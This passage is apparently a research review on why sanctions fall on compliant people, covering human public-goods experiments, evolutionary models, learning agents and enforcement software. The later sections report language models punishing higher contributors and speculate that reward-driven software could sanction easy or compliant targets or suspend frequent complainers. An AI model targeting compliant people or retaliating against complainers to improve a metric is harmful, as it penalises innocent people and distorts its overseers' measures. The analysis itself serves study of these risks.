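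Strong punishment brought contributions close to the maximum and returned earnings to about the level without punishment. But people with false records lost more, so an operator couldn't conclude from these averages alone that harsher penalties make up for mistakes. People with a record of no contribution lost an average of about 7 tokens under ordinary punishment and 10 under strong punishment.

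Contributors who were punished were less likely to contribute in the next round. The effect was weaker but still present when their record had been false, perhaps because they could see a reason for the penalty other than spite.

An enforcement system also fails when it misses people who break the rules. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) cites an experiment by Markussen, Putterman and Tyran in which recording free riders as contributors undermined cooperation about as much as recording contributors as free riders. When participants could choose, however, they disliked false accusations more. An operator who measures only total compliance would treat the two errors as equally bad, against the preferences of the people under the system.

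### A punisher outside the game

If rivalry and revenge among players cause much antisocial punishment, a punisher who doesn't compete with them should do less of it. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, added a fifth person to each group of four contributors. This person, called the authority, received a share of the pot but could not contribute to it. In some groups only the authority could punish, and in others only the four contributors could. Each punishment point had the same cost and effect in both. The 240 participants played 30 rounds with reports that were correct 100%, 75% or 50% of the time.

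Contributors often punished people who had apparently given more than they themselves had, however accurate the reports were. The authorities did not significantly punish people for giving more than the group average. The evidence for this is good when reports were accurate, because the authorities then punished people less the more they gave. It is weaker when half the reports were false, because the authorities then punished fairly indiscriminately. Their estimated extra punishment of apparently generous people was larger than the contributors', but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Each version had only eight groups, so the title's "eliminates" is too strong for the version in which half the reports were false.

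Appointing an authority to punish did not raise cooperation. With fully accurate reports, contributions were near the maximum whether peers or an authority punished, leaving little room for improvement. When half the reports were false, contributions were lower under both arrangements and did not differ significantly between them. At 75% accuracy, peers punished much more than authorities did in the first half of the game, and their groups contributed more in the second half. The extra punishment offset that gain, so earnings did not differ significantly.

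Fischer and colleagues think the authorities spared generous people because the authorities did not contribute themselves. A generous player could not make an authority look selfish, and no authority was in a feud with a contributor. But a group with a single punisher depends on that person's willingness to pay for punishment. In earlier experiments Fischer and colleagues review, some groups cooperated substantially less under a single punisher than when everyone could punish. In another experiment, cooperation was similar, but groups with peer punishment did worse because they punished more.

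### Punishers with a stake

A single punisher who also plays the game has more reason to punish generous people. In their 2019 experiment, Ambrus and Greiner had 480 students play 20 rounds in groups of five, each giving 50 points or nothing. In the "dictator" version, the computer picked one of the other four members to decide whether a given player would be punished, and that decision bound the whole group. Punishment took 60 points from the target and 5 points from each of the other four members. When members punished individually, each could remove 15 points from the target by giving up 5.

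Contributors lost almost twice as much to punishment under dictators as under individual punishment. This difference was not significant in most direct comparisons of group averages, but the main regression showed that dictators punished contributors more. Contributions averaged 27.6 points under dictators and 23.3 under individual punishment, which was not a significant increase. Players under dictators earned an average of 49.6 points per round, slightly less than the 50 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

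The dictators played the game themselves, which may explain why they treated contributors worse than Fischer and colleagues' authorities did. But the dictators could also do more damage at little personal cost, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of having a stake in the game.

Hoeft and Mill (2024), in *Abuse of power*, made one random member of each group of four the only punisher for all 30 rounds. The punisher contributed to the same pot as everyone else and paid nothing to punish. More than 80% of the punishers at least once punished someone who had given more than they had themselves. That figure includes punishers who did this only once in 90 opportunities, so it makes the behaviour seem more common than it was. Much of the punishment also enforced a double standard rather than opposing cooperation. For example, a punisher who gave 5 tokens and punished someone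 for giving 10 may have wanted that person to give 20. All four versions of the experiment had a single punisher, so they cannot show whether centralising power protected cooperators or raised contributions.

They do show how a punisher's power affects its abuse. Some punishers could remove just enough to make free riding no better than full contribution, while others could reduce anyone's earnings to zero. The more powerful punishers abused their position more over time. They did so less when the whole group could see everyone's contributions, but this made little difference among the weaker punishers. The other players could not act on what they saw.

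People can also become used to such treatment. In another laboratory experiment with a single punisher, *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* found that people generally agreed punishers should not force others to give more while contributing little themselves. But people who had randomly ended up under such a punisher considered this behavior less inappropriate. A small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that an enforcement system treats people fairly.

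A punisher may also have a financial interest in the penalties. *Punishment*, a review of research on how different societies use punishment, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee instead of profiting from each punishment. A parking company that keeps the fines its cameras generate also profits from each punishment, so its arrangement is less promising than a flat fee, even if the cameras are neutral.

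### Votes and elections

Requiring other people to agree can also restrain a punisher. In another version of Ambrus and Greiner's 2019 experiment, a group could impose the 60-point penalty on a member only if three of the other four members voted for it. With accurate records, some players still voted to punish contributors, but they never had a majority. Contributors' average loss fell from 2.1 points per round under individual punishment to zero, average contributions rose from 23.3 to 36.8 points, and earnings rose from 53.7 to 65.2.

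Voting worked less well when 10% of contributions were wrongly shown as free riding. Contributors still lost an average of 2.0 points per round, compared with 3.4 under individual punishment, because everyone voted on the same false record. A majority vote can stop one member from acting on a grudge, but it can't correct an error that misleads every voter. Having three moderators or three language models review a case therefore provides less protection than it seems to if they all read the same mistaken file.

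Elections affect how people respond to a punisher. *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011) compared elected monitors with randomly selected ones among Ugandan farmers. According to Fischer and colleagues, both kinds of monitor punished in much the same way, but people cooperated more under the elected ones. Better targeting therefore cannot explain the difference, which seems to come from the monitor's legitimacy. The comparison does not test whether a central monitor spares cooperators more than peers do, but it belongs to a line of work in which central punishment raised cooperation. *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri) found this with 1,541 farmers from 50 communities.

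In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players give others their power to punish. Peer punishment failed to overcome free riding, but groups that could transfer power sustained cooperation, because cooperators who didn't punish gave their power to people who would punish on the group's behalf. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players move between institutions and found that the appeal of a central punisher depended on how visible contributions were and on whether cooperators escaped punishment. People under an enforcement system have rarely chosen it; a benefits claimant, for example, can't move to another agency.

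### Accepting penalties from a machine

A machine that avoids punishing cooperators could still be a poor enforcer if people refused to accept its penalties. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who rejects a low offer gives up money to punish the proposer.

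The researchers ran two experiments with a total of 2,658 people from representative samples in Britain and the United States. Participants rated how socially appropriate various decisions were when a person made them and when a language model made them on a person's behalf. They could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people believe others approve of. Participants apparently did not object to machines enforcing fairness, since they considered a rejection from a machine no less appropriate than the same rejection from a human. They apparently did object to machines deciding how much people should get. When the recipient had no power to refuse, they judged a machine's offers less appropriate than a person's, and they thought it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human.

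The study provides only limited support for automated enforcement, because the participants judged penalties in a game and did not have to live with the consequences. The machine also had exact information about what the other player had offered, so the study provides little evidence about how people regard a machine that wrongly accuses them.

People may also respond differently to a machine than their stated norms suggest. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants learned they were playing with bots. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. If penalties work partly through shame, as Herrmann and colleagues suggested,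 a penalty from a machine might have less effect than one from a person. The experiment did not test this, because its bots acted as partners rather than enforcers.

Yasseri and colleagues also point out that a machine's output can gain authority through delegation and an organisation's rules. A traveller may obey a gate because it has the railway's authority, without having any view about the software. The farmers in Uganda likewise responded to how the monitor got the position.

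Experimenters have long used simple algorithms as punishers, and many model an institution as a rule under which the computer automatically fines anyone who contributes too little. Ambrus and Greiner cite an experiment by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman in which an automatic fine raised cooperation more when the group had voted for it than when the researchers imposed the same fine. So people care where a rule comes from even when a machine applies it in the same way. But the error that matters most in deployed software is treating a cooperator as a free rider, and this can't happen when the rule acts on true contributions.

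### From appointed people to software

Wrongly punished contributors would probably react similarly if software imposed the penalty, because the reaction depends more on the person punished than on who punishes them. But the size of the effect may differ. In Ambrus and Greiner's 2019 experiment, punishment discouraged contributors when individual members imposed it, but had no significant effect on them when the group voted for it or a dictator imposed it, perhaps because people take an official penalty less personally.

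Another difference is that software can make the same mistake about the same person repeatedly. The laboratory computer drew new errors in every round, so they fell on everyone about equally, and a contributor with a false record would probably have a correct one in the next round. But an access gate that confuses a traveller's name with one on a watchlist may do so at every visit. That traveller has much less reason than a student whose record is false in five rounds out of 50 to expect good conduct to bring good treatment.

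Findings about the selfishness and grudges of appointed people do not apply as easily to AI systems. Software with no stake in the game is more like Fischer and colleagues' authority than like Hoeft and Mill's punishers. If it punishes on weak evidence, that is probably because its operator set a low threshold or its training rewarded it for catching offenders.

Software could still copy a pattern from people who did have those motives. Suppose a company trained a model on the decisions of Hoeft and Mill's punishers without recording what the punishers themselves had given. If a punisher gave 5 tokens and punished everyone who gave less than 15, the model would learn a strict rule that still favours higher contributions. If a punisher took revenge on the highest contributors, the model would learn to penalise people for giving more, and its designers might not know that the motive was revenge.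 None of these experiments trained a model this way, so they show only that people with sole power to punish can make decisions that would be dangerous to copy.

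## Models of how sanctions come to fall on the compliant

Most early models of punishment could not produce antisocial punishment because cooperators could punish free riders but nobody could punish cooperators. In 2011, David Rand and Martin Nowak added options to punish cooperators and found that punishment no longer promoted cooperation. Other theorists disputed how general this result was. Meanwhile, computer scientists built artificial agents that learn whom to punish, which is closer to how a company might train an enforcement system.

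### Evolution when anyone can punish anyone

Rand and Nowak used evolutionary game theory, which models a population where each player follows a fixed strategy. Higher-earning strategies spread because other players copy them, and occasionally a player switches to a strategy at random. The theorist runs this process for a long time and records how common each strategy becomes. The players hold no grudges, so antisocial punishment can spread only if it earns more than other strategies or by chance.

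*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) compares several versions of an optional public goods game, in which a player can also stay out. Players are in groups of five. Each contributor puts 1 point in the pot, the pot triples, and everyone taking part gets an equal share. Players can then give up 1 point to fine another player 1 point. A player who stays out, called a loner, receives 1 point for certain, which is less than the 2 points each player earns if everyone contributes but more than the 0 they earn if nobody does.

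The original model had four strategies: contribute, contribute and punish free riders, free ride, or stay out as a loner. The population moves in a cycle. When everyone free rides, loners earn more and replace the free riders. Among loners, a few players who contribute together earn 2 points each, so contributing spreads. A free rider who joins four contributors then earns 2.4 points while they earn 1.4 each, so free riding returns. But if all four contributors punish, the free rider ends up with −1.6 points and each contributor with 0.4. In the long run, contributors who punish are the most common type.

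García and Traulsen consider this list of strategies biased. Two of the four contribute and only one free rides, so cooperation would be twice as common as free riding even if strategies spread purely by chance. Rand and Nowak instead let each player contribute, free ride or stay out, and decide separately whether to punish contributors, free riders and loners, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. With all of them available, cooperation collapsed, and antisocial punishment became common under a wide range of conditions.

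García and Traulsen replied to this result in *Leaving the loners alone* (2012). They accepted that free riders should be able to punish contributors, but questioned the assumption that loners take part in punishment. If loners can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain, including free riders who punish contributors. When payoffs strongly affect which strategies spread, cooperation is then as common as in the original four-strategy model.

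A simple calculation suggests why loners matter so much. Suppose four free riders punish anyone who stays out. A lone player who leaves the game receives 1 point, pays four fines and ends with −3. Leaving is no longer worthwhile, so the population keeps free riding. Loners who punish contributors block the next step of the cycle. If two contributors meet three such loners, each contributor earns 2 points and loses 3 to fines. The loners in that group also lose points by imposing the fines, but most loners meet no contributors and keep their 1 point.

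Neither assumption is right in general. García and Traulsen give the example of a group hunt, where someone who stays behind can't see who shirked, so they have no basis for punishing anyone. Experiments support this, since participants who opted out mostly avoided punishing, and low contributors did most of the antisocial punishment. Whether the hunters could punish the person who stayed behind depends on the situation, and the same is true of enforcement systems. A forum loses its power over a member who leaves, but a benefits claimant usually can't afford to leave, and a watchlist shared by several shops can still affect a customer who switches between them. Rand and Nowak's pessimistic result is a better analogy for systems that people can't escape.

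### Punishment through institutions

People often pay into a common fund for punishment, as taxpayers do for the police, instead of punishing one another directly. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) also modelled this. Before the public goods game, players chose whether to fund an institution that fined free riders, one that fined contributors, both, or neither. Supporting an institution cost 0.7 points, and each supporter added 1.5 points to its fines.

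In one version of the model, players could not see which institutions existed before deciding whether to contribute. Adding the antisocial institution reduced cooperation by about 6 percentage points and raised free riding by about 4, while loners increased from 44% to 46% of the population. García and Traulsen call this a collapse of the public good, which is a strong term for a change of that size. The free riders who funded the antisocial institution were never common, but they displaced contributors and then gave way to loners or to free riders who did better by not funding it. A form of punishment can therefore reduce cooperation even when it is rare.

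When players could see the institutions, antisocial punishment stopped being a threat. The population settled into a stable mixture in which some players funded the institution against free riders and the others contributed only when they saw that it existed. García and Traulsen's formula for the share of these opportunists is

(cost of support ÷ net gain from full cooperation)^(1 ÷ (group size − 1))

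With a cost of 0.7, a gain of 2 and groups of five, this gives 77% opportunists and 23% supporters. About 73% of groups then contain at least one supporter, and one is enough to make everyone contribute. A free rider who funded an antisocial institution would earn at most 0.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the others, so the strategy can't spread.

This result supports telling people in advance what an institution punishes. But the institutions in the model never mistake a contributor for a free rider. A platform that published its rules but misjudged who had broken them would still punish compliant users, who would have no way to avoid it.

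Other models also suggest that antisocial punishment need not destroy cooperation. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, found that punishment of free riders can evolve when a public pool funds it. Wolff (2012) concluded that the mixture of types that experimenters observe could survive evolution when both punishment and counter-punishment are costly. In theory, whether antisocial punishment prevails depends on who can punish whom, who pays, and what people know beforehand.

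Another danger is that the standard for judging people may change. In models of reputation, players decide whether to help someone based on whether that person's reputation is good or bad. García and Traulsen's 2025 review describes work by Xu and colleagues in which players could also adopt different rules for assigning reputations. Cooperation was high when everyone used one fixed, demanding rule, but collapsed when the rules could evolve. Players who acted alike earned the same even if they judged others by different rules, so nothing stopped the rules from drifting.

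Evolutionary models are a poor guide to how software acquires its behaviour. In these models, a strategy spreads by earning points in the game, whereas an enforcement system learns from the examples and rewards its developers provide.

### Agents that learn to punish

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this method in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) to study how a group learns to enforce rules. Eight agents at a time moved around a grid and ate berries worth 4 points each. One colour of berry was poisonous, but it had no effect for 100 time steps, after which every berry the agent ate was worth only 1 point. The delay made it very hard for an agent to learn which berry had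 harmed it.

Some groups had no rules. In others, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and the other agents saw any agent that ate one change colour, which marked it as a rule-breaker. Any agent could fire a beam at another, and the target lost 35 points. The agent that fired gained 15 points if the target was marked and lost 20 if it was not. Other groups also had a second taboo, against eating a harmless berry. Köster and colleagues call this second taboo a "silly rule".

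Agents in groups without rules never learned to avoid the poison. In groups with rules, agents first learned to stop punishing unmarked agents, then to punish marked ones, and then to avoid the forbidden berries. The silly rule sped this up because it gave agents more violations to practise on, and the skill of punishing is the same whatever the rule. For part of the training, groups with the silly rule earned more in total than groups with only the useful one, despite the extra punishment.

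This experiment is partly reassuring for compliant people, because agents quickly stopped punishing the innocent once they lost points for it. Their rewards implied a standard of proof, since firing at a target raised an agent's expected score only if the chance that the target was marked was above 20/35, or 57%. More worryingly, agents enforced a pointless rule as readily as a useful one. They were rewarded for punishing whoever bore the mark and had no way to judge whether a rule did any good.

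The mark was also always correct. An agent could punish the wrong target through clumsiness or confusion, but not because the environment had labelled an innocent agent as guilty. The experiment therefore omits false labels, the main problem for deployed software.

Even with perfect labels, accurate punishment was sometimes unstable. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the work, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that some populations with only one taboo learned to punish accurately and later relapsed into punishing many agents that had broken no rule. Populations with two taboos did not relapse. The group lost 55 points for each such mistake, compared with 20 for punishing a real violator. Köster and colleagues note that such instability is common in reinforcement learning and leave its cause open. Punishment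 during the relapses was indiscriminate, with no sign that the best-behaved agents fared worst.

### Agents that learn what to punish

Köster's agents were told what counted as a violation. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents had to infer the rules from whom the group punished. Each agent contained a classifier that predicted, from an image of the scene, whether the group would punish the agent in view. An agent received a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted punishment, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when the classifier did not.

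In one game, agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so everyone benefited from settling on one colour, but planting took time that an agent could spend eating. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green. Groups with the classifier agreed on a colour more often, planted more and earned more than groups without it. In this game, the classifier changed which agents were punished without increasing the amount of punishment.

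Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Early on, some agents had happened to plant blue and punish those who did not plant. This trained the classifiers to approve of blue, and the classifiers then kept the group planting it. An agent that replanted a blue patch in red was more likely to be punished for it, even though half the group preferred red. Leibo and colleagues say that human norms can also stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had made the same point in the title of their 1992 paper, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups".

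Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifiers from learning after a fixed period. When learning continued in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. The researchers could not establish why but suggest two possibilities. The classifiers may have forgotten how to treat free riding once it became rare. Or they may have learned to recommend punishing cooperators, because agents still fired at random from time to time and, with nearly everyone cooperating, most of these shots hit cooperators.

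Vinitsky and colleagues did not test the second explanation, but if it is correct, the agents learned antisocial targeting without any hostility or rivalry. The training procedure could have made this easier, because it gave punished and unpunished encounters equal total weight no matter how rare punishment became.

### Copying biased decisions

These simulations are relevant to three ways an enforcement system could learn to sanction the wrong people. The simplest is to imitate past human decisions, including moderators' rulings and users' reports.

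Vinitsky and colleagues demonstrated the basic mechanism in simulation. Their agents learned to punish what others had punished, including departures from a norm that nobody preferred. Imitation can also amplify differences in how often conduct is punished. Suppose a group punishes one kind of conduct 60% of the time and another kind 40% of the time. An agent that punishes whatever it predicts the group is at least 50% likely to punish will always punish the first kind and never the second. Vinitsky and colleagues report a similar "bandwagon" effect, in which weak early tendencies grew into firm norms.

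The records may also contain penalties that weren't meant to enforce a rule. Agents in these games sometimes fired at a rival to reach a berry first, and the classifiers treated every shot as a sign of disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues think one of the earliest lessons may have been to punish anyone who might compete for a visible berry. A trader who reports a competitor's honest advertisement as fraud adds the same kind of misleading record.

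People also learn how to punish from one another. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others respond to violations learn general rules for punishing and apply them to new cases. When people have learned from the same examples, a set of their decisions may therefore contain less independent judgement than its size suggests.

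The idea that imitation would make software sanction cooperators more than free riders remains conjecture. Andrews found no city where people who gave more received more punishment, which gives some reason to doubt it. Software that copied players in Boston would mostly spare contributors, while software that copied players in Muscat would punish them about as much as free riders, so its targeting slope would be about zero. A positive slope would require a more selective set of examples, such as acts of revenge.

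### Rewards for more sanctions or fewer complaints

A developer might instead reward a system for results that are easy to count. Köster and colleagues showed that rewards shape whom an agent punishes, but they also penalized the agent for punishing an innocent target. Without that penalty, the implied standard of proof disappears. If a wrongful punishment lost the agent 2 points instead of 20, while a correct one still earned 15, punishing would raise its expected score whenever the chance of guilt was above 12%. If every sanction earned a bonus regardless of guilt, the agent would score highest by sanctioning everyone.

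An operator would notice software that sanctioned everyone, so the number of sanctions would probably be limited. The software would then get the most reward by choosing people who were easy to sanction. Suppose a benefits agency rewards its software for each overpayment it recovers. Claimants who keep their address up to date, answer letters and report every change in income leave more records in which to find a discrepancy, and they are more likely to pay when asked than a swindler with a false address, from whom the agency recovers nothing. Rewarding recoveries could therefore produce a positive targeting slope even if nobody intended it.

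Complaints are an equally poor measure of quality. A system rewarded for reducing them might make better decisions, but it might also sanction people who rarely complain, such as those who don't speak the language of the appeal form, or suspend the most frequent complainers. Suspending a user who files ten complaints a month greatly improves the score if that user appeals once and then stops complaining. Even without any resentment, that would be retaliation as defined here, because the earlier complaints would be the reason for the sanction.

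These examples are conjecture. Neither Köster nor Vinitsky tested a reward for the number of sanctions or for a lack of complaints. The closest evidence in people is the Liberian experiment, in which punishment by leaders raised cooperation only when the leaders did not profit from it.

### Learning only from chosen cases

An enforcement system usually learns whether someone broke a rule only if it investigates that person. Its past choices about whom to investigate therefore determine what it can learn next.

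Suppose 5% of claimants cheat in both the north and the south of a city. A fraud team starts with a hunch about the north and carries out 900 of its 1,000 investigations there. It finds 45 cheats in the north and 5 in the south. Software trained to predict where the team will find cheats, without allowing for the number of investigations, would predict nine times as many in the north as in the south and send more investigators there. Software that compared rates would find 5% in both places. But if the team had never investigated anyone in the south, the software would have no rate for the south to compare.

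The two groups in this example behave the same way but are treated differently. This becomes antisocial targeting if better conduct makes an investigation more likely. A claimant who reports every small change in circumstances may trigger a review each time, and some reviews will find an honest mistake. If the agency records these mistakes as violations, software trained on those records will rate people who report changes as a risk, while claimants who report nothing will continue to appear compliant.

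Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment partly supports this route. When agents stopped doing something because the group punished it, the classifiers no longer received examples of it, and their performance fell if they kept learning. But forgetting was only one of two suggested causes of the decline, and the agents observed every punishment in the group rather than choosing which cases to investigate. The first step rests on simple arithmetic, but the step from missing examples to punishing the compliant is still conjecture. Investigating some people at random would supply the missing examples, but it would also mean investigating more people who have done nothing wrong.

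### What wrongful sanctions do to the incentive to comply

Wrongful sanctions harm the people who receive them and weaken everyone else's reason to obey. A standard calculation from the economics of law enforcement quantifies the second effect.

Let S be the size of the sanction, q1 the chance that a guilty person receives it, and q0 the chance that an innocent person does. Someone who cheats keeps the gain but expects to lose S × q1. Someone who complies still expects to lose S × q0. Complying is therefore the better choice when

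gain from cheating < S × (q1 − q0)

Suppose the sanction is 100 and the system catches 60% of cheats. If it wrongly sanctions 5% of compliant people, the incentive to comply is 100 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 55. If it wrongly sanctions 40% of them, the incentive falls to 20, and everyone who could gain between 20 and 55 by cheating now has reason to cheat. An operator who monitored only the share of cheats caught would miss this change, because that share is still 60%.

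The operator could restore the old incentive by raising the sanction to 275, since 275 × 0.20 = 55. But a compliant person would then expect to lose 110 instead of 5, so a compliant person who valued the service at 50 would leave.

The formula also separates bad calibration from antisocial targeting. If compliance counts as one unit of better conduct, the targeting slope is q0 − q1. Raising q0 from 0.05 to 0.40 changes the slope from −0.55 to −0.20, so cheats are still sanctioned more often than compliant people. If q0 rose to 0.70, the slope would be +0.10 and the incentive to comply would be −10, so people would do better to break the rule even if breaking it gained them nothing.

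A weaker incentive of this kind may explain why free riders in the 16-city experiment responded less to punishment where antisocial punishment was common. But the formula assumes that people know both probabilities and care only about their expected losses. Many people obey rules out of conviction or habit and would keep complying even when the incentive is small. Others get angry when they are penalized unfairly, as the contributors in Grechenig and colleagues' experiment may have done when they gave less after being punished.

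An average q0 can also hide people who have no incentive to comply. If an access gate wrongly stops the same 2% of honest travellers on every visit, the average q0 is 0.02, but for those travellers it is 1, so they gain nothing by obeying the rules.

### When most of the people sanctioned are innocent

In the opening example, 1% of a million users broke a rule, and 77% of the people the software sanctioned were innocent. Catching more violators would lower that share only slightly. If the software caught 90% of violators instead of 60%, and still wrongly flagged 2% of everyone else, it would sanction 9,000 violators and the same 19,800 compliant users, so 69% of the people sanctioned would be innocent.

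Even if the software caught every violator, 66% of those it sanctioned would be innocent. To cut that share to 10% while still catching 90% of violators, the platform would have to lower its false positive rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

The share of violators in the population, or base rate, has a larger effect. The table varies the base rate among a million accounts and keeps the detection rate at 90% and the false positive rate at 2%.

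| Accounts that violate | Violators sanctioned | Innocent users sanctioned | Innocent share of those sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 96% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 30% |
| 20% | 180,000 | 16,000 | 8% |

A company that tested its software on a sample in which 20% of accounts were violators would find that 92% of its sanctions were correct. If it then deployed the same software where 1% of accounts were violators, only 31% of sanctions would be correct, even though the software's error rates for violators and for compliant accounts had not changed.

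The same system still gives people a strong reason to comply. With a sanction of 100, the incentive is 100 × (0.90 − 0.02) = 88, much higher than in either of the earlier cases. Deterrence depends on how differently the system treats the guilty and the innocent, but the share of sanctioned people who are innocent also depends on how many guilty and innocent people there are. An operator can therefore truthfully say that its software deters violations even if most of the people it sanctions have done nothing wrong. But users don't know q1 and q0. They hear from people who have lost their accounts, and if most of those people are innocent, users may conclude that obeying the rules makes little difference.

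Successful enforcement increases the share of sanctioned users who are innocent. If deterrence halves violations from 1% to 0.5% and the software stays the same, it sanctions 4,500 violators and 19,900 compliant users, so the innocent share rises from 69% to 82%. Once almost everyone cooperates, most of the remaining punishment falls on cooperators, which Vinitsky and colleagues suggested might have misled their classifiers. If a platform retrained its software on these sanctions and treated each one as a violation unless the user won an appeal, most of its examples of rule-breakers would be compliant users.

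## Experiments with language models in punishment games

Köster's and Vinitsky's agents learned whom to punish from rewards alone. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including accounts of fairness, crime and revenge, before anyone gives it the power to punish. To find out what tendencies this training produces, researchers write the rules of an economic experiment into a prompt, ask the model for its move and record the answer as they would a student participant's.

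The tokens a model gives up are worth nothing outside the game. Most of these experiments focus more on how much models punish than on whom they punish.

### The 16-city game with language models

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four copies of the same language model play Herrmann and colleagues' game, both with and without punishment. The models came from the publicly downloadable Qwen 2.5 family and ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

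The table gives average contributions in the final round, followed by the targeting slope, which is positive when agents that contribute more receive more punishment.

| Parameters | Without punishment | With punishment | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
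| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Punishment lowered final contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Teo puts the usual gain in people at about 12 tokens. The difference arises partly because people's contributions fall over time when they can't punish, by 0.91 tokens a round among the St. Gallen students Teo used for comparison. The models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose, so punishment had no decline to prevent. The closest human results are from Athens and Riyadh, where contributions were also slightly lower with punishment.

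In three of the six models, agents that gave more received more punishment, a pattern Andrews found in no city. If Teo counted punishment in points, as the prompts do, an agent run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model that gave ten tokens more than another would receive about six more points on average, enough to remove 18 tokens. The largest model punished low contributors more, and its punishment increased more steeply as contributions fell than is typical of people.

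Teo also changed the name of the penalty while keeping its cost and effect the same. The 14-billion-parameter agents' final contributions were 10.70 tokens when the prompt used the word "punishment", but only 5.92 when it referred to assigning points. That gap is more than twice the effect of introducing punishment in the main run. At 7 billion parameters, final contributions were 16.03 tokens when the penalty was called a fee, slightly more than without any punishment. Teo attributes the lower contributions under punishment to its economic cost because no label had a consistent effect across model sizes. But the labels changed contributions so much that the harm from punishment may depend partly on the prompt.

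### Why some models punished contributors

Teo tested for retaliation by comparing the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlations were between −0.13 and 0.12, and Teo concludes that revenge did not drive the punishment. However, the punishment prompts printed in the paper list only the current round's contributions and don't mention any earlier punishment. If the agents saw nothing else when they punished, they didn't know they had been punished and couldn't retaliate. In that case, the correlations don't show how a model would treat someone it knew had punished it.

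Teo instead describes the punishment of contributors as a reflex that is already present in the first round. This fits the models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, whose first-round slopes were above 1, but not the 7-billion-parameter model, which began by punishing low contributors and had a positive slope only when all rounds were counted together. The first round supplies a tenth of the data, so its slope may be due to chance. Contributions may also have been spread differently in later rounds.

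Some of the models may have misread the task. The prompt lists contributions such as 14, 8 and 11 and asks for a number from 0 to 10 beside each member's name. A model that loosely copied the contributions, or treated the points as marks for good conduct, would produce a positive slope without anything resembling resentment. Teo reports that the slope changed substantially with the wording, as this explanation would predict, but did not test whether the models understood what the points did. Antisocial targeting does damage even when it comes from misunderstanding rather than hostility.

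Teo also gives no margins of error for the slopes, and all six models belong to one family from 2024. When the software couldn't find a number in a model's answer, it recorded zero punishment. Teo argues that this affects the total amount of punishment more than the slope, but it could distort the slope too if unreadable answers were more common at some contribution levels. The paper is a single-author working draft, and Teo calls the targeting result a secondary observation that needs replication. The result is reasonable evidence that a language model can punish contributors more than free riders, but weak evidence of how often models do so.

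### Models that prefer rewards

When models can reward one another as well as punish, they mostly reward. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which players choose between an institution that allows rewards and punishments and one that allows neither. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds, choosing an institution each round. Those that joined the one with sanctions could spend up to 20 extra tokens on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on a reward gave another agent one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away.

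The human players in Gürerk's experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. The models' ratios ranged from 0.00 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Meta's Llama 3.3 had a ratio of 0.06 and contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, slightly more than the human players did.

Agents can punish a fair amount even when the ratio is low. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so if a group earns less than its contributions should have produced, punishment must have destroyed the rest. The Llama agents' contributions should have earned each of them about 51.2 tokens per round, but they earned 46.8. Each point of punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so the missing 4.4 tokens imply about one point of punishment per agent per round.

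By the same calculation, punishment destroyed roughly 2, 5 and 11 tokens per agent per round at o3-mini's low, medium and high reasoning settings. Contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens between the low and high settings, but earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0, below the 40 that agents would have earned if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. The results at the high setting varied widely, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but the pattern resembles that of the human groups that spent more on enforcement than they gained from it.

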